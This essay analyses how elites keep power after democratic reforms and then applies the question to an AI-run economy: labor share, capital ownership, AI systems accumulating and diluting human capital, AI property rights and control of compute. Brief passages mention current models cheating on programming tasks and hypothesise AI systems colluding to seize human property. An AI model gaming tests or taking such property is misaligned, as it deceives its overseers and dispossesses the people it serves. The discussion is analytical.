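| Democracy, after they respond | $11,400 | 67% |

Outside a democracy, the landowners stop spending at $3,400 because another dollar would raise their chance of winning by too little to be worth it. In a democracy, spending $3,400 would leave them $8,000 further behind, and at that point an extra dollar is worth more than it costs. They therefore spend exactly $8,000 more, which closes the gap, and they win as often as they would outside a democracy.

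Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*. The workers' average wage is the same with or without democracy. The only difference in the example is that the landowners waste another $8,000 on politics. The $11,400 is only about 3% of the $360,000 they stand to gain, so an elite could probably keep this up after losing most of its fortune.

In a second version of the model, overturning a constitution takes more power than setting economic policy. Elections can then continue for many years while the elite usually gets the wage policy it wants, a pattern that Acemoglu and Robinson call *captured democracy*. Under their assumptions, the elite gets its preferred economic policy even more often in a democracy than outside one, because it has an extra reason to spend, since a large enough victory would end democracy. Workers still support democracy if it gives them other things they value,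 such as a choice of public services.

### When the offset fails

Complete invariance, in which the elite fully offsets the reform, requires strong assumptions. A dollar must buy as much power under democracy as without it, so the offset is only partial if honest courts make bribery less effective. Each additional unit of power must cost no more than the last. Democracy must also add the same amount to the workers' strength every year.

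In this model, a moderately larger democratic advantage makes democracy more expensive for the elite, which then spends more to avoid it, so the workers are no better off. The effect may be very small, though. In the example, doubling η from $4,000 to $8,000 raises the landowners' chance of winning from 67.0% to 67.3%.

A very large advantage for the workers can instead make democracy permanent. If even in their worst year the workers are stronger than an elite that spends nothing, a small amount of spending gives the elite no chance of winning. Each landowner may then decide to spend nothing. Whether this happens can depend on how much the landowners expect one another to spend.

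The elite also spends less on keeping power when it has less to gain from it. If workers can easily leave for a factory town, landowners can't push wages far below the competitive level, so they gain less from controlling the government. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect political reforms to work better alongside economic ones. They contrast the American South with England in 1688, where Parliament gained power over the king and trading monopolies were also abolished.

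The model is hard to test directly because much of the spending is secret. Anyone can explain a disappointing reform by saying the elite must have increased its de facto power, just as analysts blamed lost wars on a lack of will. A good test would compare places with the same formal rules where elites had different opportunities to build de facto power.

### Families that stayed rich

Some of the best-known evidence on persistent elites concerns their wealth, which can survive without political control. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) studied white Southern families after emancipation. Their wealth losses were 38% at the median and 75% at the top, according to Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable*.

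Ager and colleagues compared households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. Their sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and their grandsons had completely caught up by 1940. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the grandsons surpassed their counterparts in education and occupation.

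"Recovered" here means caught up with the other families. Suppose two families each had $50,000 in 1860, one with half of it in slaves and the other with a tenth. Emancipation leaves them with $25,000 and $45,000. If their sons each have $20,000 in 1900, the first family has fully recovered in this sense, although both are much poorer than before the war.

Marriages and connections among elite families may have helped the sons recover, while inherited skills seem to have mattered less. If so, a measure of the families' wealth in 1870 would have left out a resource they still had. But the study covers wealth and careers, so it doesn't show whether the families that recovered fastest also controlled local government.

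China is a clearer example of an elite's economic advantage surviving its loss of control. The Communists took the old elite's land and kept its members out of power, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76 attacked their remaining advantages. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues found that grandchildren of the pre-revolutionary elite still earn 16% more than other people and have over 11% more years of schooling, or about one extra year for someone who would otherwise have nine. They also found evidence that families passed on knowledge and values, and that their kinship networks survived.

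The 16% income advantage shows that confiscation didn't erase everything a landlord family had, though it is far smaller than the gap between a landlord and a tenant before the revolution. But the model concerns who decides policy, and higher income is little evidence that the old landlords still govern China.

Policies can also outlast the people who made them. Acemoglu and Robinson mention countries, including Bolivia and Mexico, where a new elite replaced the old one and then governed in much the same way. Tracking elite families in these countries would show a complete break, even though policies hardly changed.

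### Landowners and village councils

Evidence of political control from the Indian state of Maharashtra is closer to the model. In *Clientelism in Indian Villages*, Anderson, Francois and Kotwal (2015) found that village council elections there were freely contested and fairly counted, with high participation and no coercion. Yet landowning minorities undermined policies that would have moved income to the poor majority.

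In *One Kind of Democracy* (2015), Anderson, Francois and colleagues compare villages where the Marathas, historically the dominant caste, owned the most land with villages where another caste did. They surveyed about 9,000 households in 300 villages in 2007. The table shows the differences they report.

| Outcome | Villages where Marathas own the most land |
|---|---|
| Chance that the village head is a Maratha | 22 percentage points higher (40 where the post is open to all castes) |
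| Use of a public jobs program | about 8% lower |
| Farm wages | 8–10% lower |
| Crop yields | over 7,000 rupees per acre higher |
| Households giving money or labor to village projects | 18 percentage points higher |

The jobs program would have raised wages by offering poor people an alternative to farm work. The central and state governments paid for it, and the village only had to run it. Yet it operated in just 20% of the villages surveyed, even though more than 40% of households were below the poverty line.

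Anderson and colleagues think landowners buy votes with private insurance. A Maratha landowner may lend a worker money for a wedding or get a sick relative into a government hospital, and in return the worker votes for the landowner's candidate. The ballot is anonymous, but a village of about 400 households has five or six wards, so a landowner can make a good guess about how the 70 or 80 households in each ward voted.

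People in Maratha-dominated villages were more likely to say in a survey that they trusted their neighbors and that large landowners wouldn't cheat them, so the arrangement doesn't look oppressive in the survey data. The workers do get help in emergencies, which poor people will give up a lot for, but the landowners have reason to keep them in need of it. One farmer told the researchers about a belt of villages where Maratha farmers had stopped the government from building roads, because road work would have drawn laborers away from the fields. Workers from outside finally built the roads.

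The villages had similar soil and climate, but castes did not get their land at random, so other differences between the villages could explain part of the gap. Maratha leaders' villages had no more public goods and used less outside money, which counts against the idea that these leaders were simply better at their jobs. Trust was also higher in their villages, so they didn't seem to rule by setting the poor against one another.

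A later reform in the same state made it possible to test whether a change in voting rules could weaken these elites. In 2017 Maharashtra let villagers elect the head of the council directly rather than have council members choose, and in 2020 it went back to the old system. Councils hold elections in different years, so which system a village used depended on when its council's term ended. *Democratic Deepening or Elite Persistence?* (Heinze 2025) compared 604 councils and found that directly elected heads had more real authority.

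Directly elected council heads were more likely to come from the traditional elite. Under the old system, elites could get a compliant person elected in a small ward and then privately arrange who became head. When Heinze asked why they didn't run themselves, a senior election official replied, "Why doesn't Mukesh Ambani run for Prime Minister of India?", referring to the billionaire industrialist. Direct elections made indirect control riskier, so more elites ran for head themselves. Heinze found less outside interference in the councils but no evidence that elite dominance had weakened.

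### Soeharto's last mayors

Indonesia's transition to democracy comes close to a test of the model. General Soeharto's dictatorship collapsed unexpectedly in May 1998, but the new government let the district mayors he had appointed finish their five-year terms, which had started in different years. A mayor appointed in 1994 left in 1999, while one appointed in early 1998 could stay until 2003 and had several years under the new democracy to build alliances.

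Martinez-Bravo, Mukherjee and Stegmann (2017), in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Elite Capture*, compared districts about a decade after the transition. The timing of the mayors' appointments was unrelated to a district's earlier public services, economic conditions or support for Soeharto's party. Districts that had kept their old mayors longest were 30% more likely to have a mayor with close ties to the Soeharto regime than districts that had kept them for the shortest time. If the figure were 50% in the second group, it would be 65% in the first.

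Soeharto's party won more votes in the same districts, and elections for mayor there were less competitive. These districts had worse health and education services, and companies there were more likely to report regular extortion by soldiers and police. Poor services didn't reduce a later mayor's chance of re-election, which suggests that voters had trouble holding mayors to account.

Martinez-Bravo and colleagues explain these results with a version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model in which an elite with more time in office invests more in de facto power. According to historical accounts, mayors did this by hiring loyal officials, buying local media and forming alliances with criminal gangs and army units. The gangs and army units intimidated voters and council members in return for freedom to extort money.

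This is stronger evidence than the comparison of villages, because every district had the same laws and the date of a mayor's appointment was close to random. But districts whose old mayors stayed longer also had fewer years of elected mayors afterwards, so part of the gap in services could come from a late start and might close with time. The greater support for Soeharto's party is harder to explain this way.

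### When new voters changed policy

Other studies find that formal rights had large effects. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara studied electronic voting in Brazil. Voters previously had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. This was hard for people who could barely read, and many of their votes were blank or invalid. The new machines showed voters a photograph of the candidate before they confirmed their choice.

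In Brazil's 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff and found that the machines turned invalid votes equal to more than a tenth of turnout into valid ones. He then compared states, because states with more people in large municipalities got most of this benefit four years before the others. The change raised state spending on health care by about a third over eight years. Less-educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies, but better-educated mothers did not.

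The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 reversed much of Southern elites' suppression of the Black vote. It suspended literacy tests, which officials had used to reject Black applicants, and sent federal examiners to register voters. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2014) compared counties with larger and smaller Black populations, in Southern states that had used literacy tests and in those that hadn't. Where the tests ended, turnout and state funding rose in counties with larger Black populations. A 10% rise in turnout went with roughly a 10% rise in state funds.

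In India, a constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council head positions for women, and officials chose the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan for *Women as Policy Makers* (2004). Councils with a reserved post invested more in what local women asked for. They spent more on drinking water in both states, but improved roads only in West Bengal, where women complained about them more often than men did.

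Reserved seats also seem to have made a difference in Maharashtra, where Anderson and Francois found that governance in a sample of villages improved dramatically when a post was reserved. Formal rules can evidently change some outcomes even in a state where landowners have great influence over wages.

Vote trading doesn't always favor landowners. *Clientelistic Politics and Pro-Poor Targeting* (Mookherjee and Nath, 2021) followed households in West Bengal from 1998 to 2008 and found that anti-poverty benefits went disproportionately to the poor. Politicians had reason to favor poor households, which were more likely than others to reward a benefit with a vote. In Maharashtra, by contrast, landowners supplied much of the help themselves and wanted to keep the public programs out.

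The West Bengal voters, however, could use their votes to get welfare payments but probably not better roads. Bardhan, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Voters Respond to Welfare vis-à-vis Public Good Programs?*, found that voters there supported politicians who gave them private benefits but not those who provided local public goods, although they said they had gained from both. When new constituency boundaries changed the level of electoral competition, higher levels of government reallocated only the private benefits among villages.

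### What separates the two groups

The table compares the reforms by who enforced them and what the old elite stood to lose.

| Reform | Enforcement | What the elite stood to lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for Black men in the South after the Civil War | Federal troops, until they left | Cheap plantation labor | Little lasting change |
| Village elections in Maharashtra | Fair counting of votes | Cheap farm labor | Landowners kept wages low |
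| Elected mayors in Indonesia | Weak where soldiers and gangs helped the elite | Public money and contracts | Worst where old mayors stayed longest |
| Voting machines in Brazil | Built into the machine | Part of the state budget | More health spending |
| US Voting Rights Act | Federal examiners and courts | Part of the state budget | More money for counties with more Black residents |
| Council posts for women in India | Random choice of villages, set by law | Some control over local projects | More of what women had asked for |

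Enforcement mattered in the American South. Black men's right to vote stayed in the Constitution after federal troops left, but it had little effect until the federal government enforced it again through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The Act also required many Southern governments to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in practice in 2013, which weakened enforcement without changing the constitutional right to vote.

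The elite's stake in local labor seems to fit the cases better than enforcement, which can't be the whole explanation because officials in Maharashtra counted the votes fairly. A public jobs program competes with landowners for workers, whereas a new well does them little harm and may even benefit them. By the late 1960s, machines were picking almost all of the South's cotton, so planters had much less reason to keep Black workers poor and dependent. The model predicts this when an elite gains less from controlling policy.

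Secret ballots probably help too, but they provide less secrecy when there are fewer voters. A landowner who can't see individual ballots may still be able to punish a ward of 75 households that votes the wrong way, but no one could punish millions of voters in a Brazilian state election.

Six reforms that differ in at least three ways are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The studies also measured different outcomes, and reserved posts might bring new wells to a village without changing its farm wages. A useful test would compare both outcomes in villages with and without a reserved post. If elites' dependence on labor is the main obstacle, reserved posts should affect the jobs program least where landowners employ the most workers.

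### Counting votes and offices

The evidence suggests that some ways of counting votes and offices as power resources are much better than others. Brazil's voting machines gave nobody a new right to vote, so the change they made would have shown up in the number of valid ballots but not in the number of eligible voters. In the American South, few Black politicians held seats in state legislatures when state money began to shift, so turnout was a better early sign of Black influence than the number of Black legislators.

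Even the number of valid votes has limits as an indicator. Indonesian districts had the same electoral system, but the degree of elite control varied with how long the old mayor had stayed in office. Votes can also lead to a real transfer of office, as in the Indian state of Bihar, where the first lower-caste coalition ended centuries of upper-caste dominance. *Politics of Dignity* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes this as a dramatic shift in the balance of power.

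Counting the offices a group holds can give the wrong direction of change in its power. After Maharashtra introduced direct elections, more council heads came from the traditional elite. A researcher who counted them would conclude that the elite had become more powerful, when it may only have stopped using substitutes to hold office on its behalf. The same researcher would have taken the earlier, more diverse group of heads as evidence of equality.

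Some women in reserved posts are also substitutes for their husbands. Seminar's *Are husbands the problem?* describes Meena, a 65-year-old with no formal education who became a village head after her husband, a longtime council member, suggested that she run. The essay argues that husbands often, but not always, limit the power of women in office. Chattopadhyay and Duflo's results support the view that there are exceptions, because councils led by women would not have followed women's requests more closely if every female head had obeyed her husband.

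To find out whether an officeholder has power, a researcher needs some sign of what happens when the officeholder and the local elite want different things. Heinze used resignations, which are already in official records, and collected data on them from more than 1,300 councils. Village elites sometimes ask a council head to resign partway through a term so that someone else can have a turn. Some heads resign for other reasons, such as illness, but if heads in one group of villages regularly leave halfway through their terms, the elites there probably control the office whoever holds it.

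## If humans own the capital in an AI-run economy, do they keep influence?

Once machines could pick the cotton, planters in the American South had less reason to keep Black workers poor. But the workers also lost much of their bargaining power, because the planters no longer needed them. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI takes over the work that made people necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen to nearly everyone without any AI system seizing power.

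In their account, the economy serves people fairly well because it needs them as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. Workers can also strike, or refuse to join an industry they consider harmful. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and buy less, and companies they consider harmful can use AI instead of recruiting them. AI would also take over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, because companies that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind their rivals.

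Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version of this *relative disempowerment*. People stay rich, perhaps through investments or government payments, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Rapid growth could hide the change. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Labor's shrinking share

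American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' share can fall even when their pay rises, if profits grow faster. The rest of gross domestic income includes self-employed people's income and an allowance for worn-out equipment, as well as profits.

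A different official measure of the labor share was also at a record low (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues describe a labor share that stayed near 60% for over a century. Their figure counts some self-employed income as pay, so comparing it with 49.6% overstates the fall.

It is unclear how much of the fall in workers' share of economic output comes from AI. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline is explained by automation, weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income.

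Future wages depend partly on whether some tasks will always require people. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham compares two scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh. If tasks can become more complex without limit, some always remain for people, and wages hold up. If there is a limit, as the finite capacity of the human brain suggests, AI eventually does every task and wages collapse. Nottingham adds that even the first scenario may not protect workers' share of income, because high wages for the remaining tasks would give companies a strong reason to automate them.

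People whose work nobody needs can live on what they own or on what others give them. Government benefits depend on political influence, so ownership is the main economic resource these people would have left.

### Who would own the robots?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect that capital owners would receive almost all income in a fully automated economy. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate unless something interrupts it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so building more hammers makes each one less valuable and hands more valuable.

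Suppose the amount of capital doubles. If the return on each unit falls by 60%, owners' total income falls by a fifth, and workers gain from having more equipment. If the capital consists of robots that need no workers, the return might fall by only 10%, and owners' total income would rise by 80%. Trammell and Patel think that in the second case the owners' share of income would approach 100%.

The Gini coefficient, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the American figure would probably rise above 0.75, because the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, and ordinary houses are of little use for making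 robots. The Gini for shares in public companies is over 0.9, and 42% of Americans own none.

Inequality could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Owning capital could preserve influence for some people and not for others. If a thousand families owned all the capital, the human share would still be 100%, even though everyone else owned none.

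Trammell and Patel think democracies could prevent this with a progressive tax on capital. They expect redistribution to become easier in one way, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But owners could avoid the tax by investing elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year and owners reinvest all their returns in a low-tax country, that country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one in around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this will take less than a year.

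The tax also requires voters to keep control of the government after it stops needing their work. Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power by being "sufficient for destruction" instead of necessary for production. This seems a weak basis for democracy, especially since they also warn that a robot army would make revolutions easier to suppress.

They say little about whether AI systems could become owners themselves. In their model, the world ends up belonging to whoever starts rich, saves the most and invests for the long run. An AI system that owned property would start poor, but it could save almost all its income and, because it need not die, invest indefinitely.

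### The aristocrats' example

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that humans would keep control even if they owned all the capital at the start. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but became minor players within one or two centuries.

Millidge gives several reasons. Land was the main form of capital until factories and railways earned much higher returns, and people who understood farming didn't necessarily understand factories. Investing across the whole economy would have helped, but most of the growth came from new firms, which outsiders often couldn't buy into. Many of these started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they hardly needed the aristocrats' money.

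The historical record fits the end of this story better than the middle. In the 1870s, about 7,500 families still owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to The New York Review of Books. Landowners dominated Parliament for most of the 19th century, according to a Macmillan history textbook, and the historian David Cannadine argues that they were as powerful as ever at the start of the century's last quarter, according to First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay*. By then Britain had been industrializing for about a hundred years.

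Britain's hereditary peers kept their wealth even longer than their political power. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) used records of what peers left when they died and found that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War. The average reached over £20 million in today's money in the early 20th century and later fell to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Other rich people's share of national wealth was also shrinking, so the peers' decline doesn't seem to be due to a particular inability to handle modern capitalism.

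Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* studied 250 landowners from three English counties and found that they kept up their personal wealth through a long farming depression by moving money from land into safer investments. Both studies largely leave out land that the holder did not own outright because of a family settlement, so they are better evidence that the families diversified than that their total wealth held up.

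The aristocrats' political decline began in the 1880s, after Parliament introduced the secret ballot and as it gave many farm workers the vote. The peers' average wealth didn't fall until about 40 years later, so anyone who used it to track their power would have noticed the loss that late. A landowner who sold an estate and bought railway shares might have stayed just as rich, but he no longer had tenants who depended on him.

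This history supports Millidge's claim that owners can lose control, but gives less support to his explanation that newcomers outgrow them. Unlike industrialists, who could legally own factories and keep the profits, AI systems generally can't own property. Even if they could earn wages, anyone could run more copies of the same system, and competition between the copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving nothing to save.

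### A small pool that grows faster

Suppose an AI system does get some capital. Humans have 100 units, which grow by 2% a year after they have paid for everything they consume. The AI system controls 1 unit, which grows by 10% a year. The two are equal when

100 × 1.02ᵗ = 1.10ᵗ,

which gives *t* = ln 100 / ln(1.10/1.02), or about 61 years.

| Year | Human capital | AI-controlled capital | Human share |
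|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 30 | 181 | 17 | 91% |
| 61 | 335 | 335 | 50% |
| 100 | 724 | 13,781 | 5% |

Nobody takes anything from the humans, and after a century they are more than seven times richer. Their disempowerment is relative, because total wealth grows faster than theirs. It could become absolute for anything in fixed supply. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, it rises about 144-fold over the century, and the humans can afford only a twentieth as much land as before.

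The human share is also a poor early warning here. It is still 91% after 30 years, even though the growth rates that will reduce it to 5% have been in place from the start.

The AI system could catch up with humans without being a better investor. If both earn 10% a year, but humans spend eight of every ten units they earn while the AI system reinvests everything, human capital grows by only 2% a year. If humans spent two of every ten units instead, their capital would grow by 8% a year and the AI pool would need about 251 years to catch up.

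Millidge expects AI systems to acquire their first capital through leakage. Human investors can't predict exactly what a new kind of business will be worth, so they can't capture all of its value. He argues that even a 1% leak would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing.

The human share of capital can take a very long time to shrink. Suppose that capital owned by humans and by AI systems earns the same return, everyone reinvests all of it, and AI systems keep a fixed fraction of the return on human-owned capital. If they keep half, the human share halves each time the economy quadruples, which would take about 47 years at 3% annual growth and about five years at 30%. If they keep 1%, the economy has to double 100 times before the human share halves. Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would make dilution fast.

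The 61-year example works only if the law lets an AI system own capital, or control a company or trust that does, and protects that capital as it would a person's. The difference in growth rates must also last for decades, without shortages of workers, land or energy slowing the AI pool down. A tax could stop the dilution. If the government took about 7% of the AI pool each year and gave it to people to spend, both pools would grow by 2% and the human share would stay at 99%.

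### Owning everything and choosing nothing

Suppose that only humans can own property, so they hold 100% of the capital, but AI makes every investment decision. The human share will always be 100%, whatever the AI does with the money.

Whether the owners have influence depends on whether outcomes would change if they wanted something else. Someone whose AI system funds hospitals when she tells it to counts as a human owner, but so does someone who approves whatever his system proposes because he can't follow its reasoning.

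Owners who insist on their own choices may earn much less. Suppose the AI system's plan earns 10% a year and an owner's preferred plan earns 6%. After 30 years, an owner who always overrode the system would have about a third as much as one who started with the same amount and never did. Over time, a growing share of the capital would belong to people who don't use it to direct anything.

Human owners could still decide how to spend their income. But if their capital produces 30 units a year, and the AI system reinvests 27 and pays out 3, their spending directly guides only a tenth of that output. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of output.

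Control of shareholder votes could pass to AI in the same way. The big index fund firms already vote on their savers' behalf. If one of them let an AI system decide how to vote, the savers would own as much as before, and company records would list the same shareholders.

Millidge points out that managers already know far more than investors about the companies they run, and that investors can usually do little beyond preventing the worst abuses. AI managers would widen this gap if they worked faster and understood more than their owners. He concludes that humans might permanently lose control long before they lose ownership.

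Owners can delegate decisions without losing influence. People who hire a good financial adviser usually get more of what they want. The owners in the example are disempowered only if the law lets them hand over every decision and they either can't tell good decisions from bad ones or can't afford to dismiss the AI system. If they could use a second AI system to check the first, and replace either cheaply, they might keep a lot of influence.

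### Would ownership still count?

Both examples assume that property rights survive. The blog post *On owning galaxies* disputes this assumption, and in particular the idea that shares in OpenAI might one day buy whole galaxies. It argues that property always rests on force. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took their gold. Similarly, a chief executive who controlled a superintelligent AI system would have little reason to step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

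The blogger Scott Alexander replied that money could survive if AI systems kept following published rules like those companies train them on now, which include obeying the law. Companies, investors and governments would object if anyone tried to change those rules to serve one person. Existing institutions might then carry on into a much richer future, partly because nobody has time to replace them. Critics answered that current models cheat on programming tasks, which suggests that they haven't fully absorbed the rules. Alexander claimed only that if humanity survives, it may be because this kind of training eventually succeeded, not that current training is good enough.

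In another essay, Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers a kinder way for property to stop mattering, in which well-meaning AI systems even out human inequalities. He isn't optimistic, because companies would have to tell the systems to use their own moral judgment.

AI systems might also respect human property for selfish reasons. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone fears being next. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) introduces him as chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

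Whether this fear would be enough to protect human property depends on how much humans own. Suppose AI systems hold 60% of all wealth and could take the other 40% from humans, but doing so would create a 10% risk that they later lose everything in the same way. Taking it would raise the wealth they can expect to keep from 60% to 90%, so they would gain from it. If humans held only 5%, taking it would lower the AI systems' expected wealth from 95% to 90%. Human property would therefore be in most danger while people still own a lot but can no longer defend it.

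Assadi's argument fails if AI systems can agree to protect one another's property and exclude humans. *On owning galaxies* predicts that they will do this if they recognize property at all. The Spanish took Aztec gold while keeping property law among themselves. The argument therefore depends on whether an AI system would see an attack on human owners as a threat to its own property.

Governments might also stop protecting owners they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended rights partly because they depended on citizens for taxes, work and military service. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to give its citizens a say.

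Countries that live on oil revenue or similar income, called *rentier states*, offer a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia charges its citizens no personal income tax and has no elected national parliament. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one, so people who already have political rights can keep them when the government needs their taxes less. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, however. A state that used AI for those jobs too would have less reason than any oil state to keep its citizens content.

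### Letting AI systems own property

Some people who write about AI would accept a shrinking human share if the change were peaceful. They point out that many aristocrats lived well after losing their dominance, and say people could likewise be much richer in an economy they no longer ran. They also argue that if AI systems have preferences or experiences that matter morally, it would be wrong to deny them a part in shaping the future just because they aren't biological.

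Sharing power with AI systems could also make humans safer, according to *AI rights for human safety*, a law article. It uses game theory to argue that humans and AI systems each have reason to disable the other first, even though a conflict would harm both. It proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can, so that both sides have something to gain from peaceful trade. Assadi adds that AI companies would then have to persuade their systems to hand over some of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them, which would give the companies a commercial reason to build cooperative systems.

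These proposals would remove the main legal obstacle to dilution. People who care mostly about living standards might accept this, since humans keep getting richer in absolute terms in the 61-year example. They would still need to worry about land and energy prices, and about whether the AI majority would keep respecting their property. People who want humans to keep steering the economy have more reason to object.

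Millidge recommends nearly the opposite policy. He wants to prevent the creation of independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, while allowing AI tools and agents that do limited tasks for people. If this worked, the AI pool in the 61-year example would never get its first unit. But a ban on AI ownership alone would not help owners who approve whatever their AI systems propose, because those owners already own everything.

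## Does a share of compute show who controls AI?

Much of the capital in an AI-run economy would be *compute*, the chips and data centers that train and run AI systems. The word can also mean the amount of calculation they perform. Compute is easier to count than most power resources because only a few firms make advanced AI chips, customs records show where the chips are shipped, and satellites can photograph the buildings that house them. A better training method is harder to track, since an employee can memorize it and take it to another company.

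Governments can also block a shipment of chips, but they can't easily stop an idea from spreading. This makes compute attractive to people who study how to govern AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power.

### Chips, megawatts and calculations

Researchers measure compute in chips, electrical power or calculations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts calculations per second into *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, the group divides a chip's top speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 count as about 2.5 each.

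In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this to one of China's largest AI data centers. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images, estimated how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably there. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 170 megawatts.

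A country's share of compute depends on the unit used to measure it. The regional totals in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) imply that China has about 22% of the world's data center power, but they include data centers that do no AI work. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of AI computing capacity, because many of its chips are slower, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data.

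By the same measure of capacity, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large clusters, put the American share at 75% and China's at 15%.

Smuggling makes China's total especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. If the estimate for the other two-thirds is right, China's total was between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

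Even an accurate count of calculations per second can be a misleading measure of what chips can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that performance at *inference* (running a finished model) can improve much more than one would expect from raw speed.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that develop the leading models often own very little of it. The table combines the ownership information with estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

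| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
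| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX, its parent |

Epoch AI estimates that the chips running worldwide at that time were equivalent to 12–16 million H100s. OpenAI therefore used about 11–15% of the world's compute but owned almost none of it.

### One data center, four holders

The owner of the chips, the customer who rents them, the developer whose model runs on them and the state whose law applies can all be different parties. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user, although the two companies compete.

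| Role | Holder at Colossus 1 | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | SpaceXAI | Whether to keep renting out the chips |
| Cloud customer | Anthropic | What the chips work on |
| Developer | Anthropic | How it trains the model to behave |
| State | United States | Who may buy, rent or export the chips |

If Colossus 1 were the only data center in the world, SpaceXAI would have 100% of compute by ownership and 0% by use, and Anthropic would have the reverse. Both measures would be correct. An owner can withhold compute when a contract ends, but until then the customer decides whether to train a new model or serve more users.

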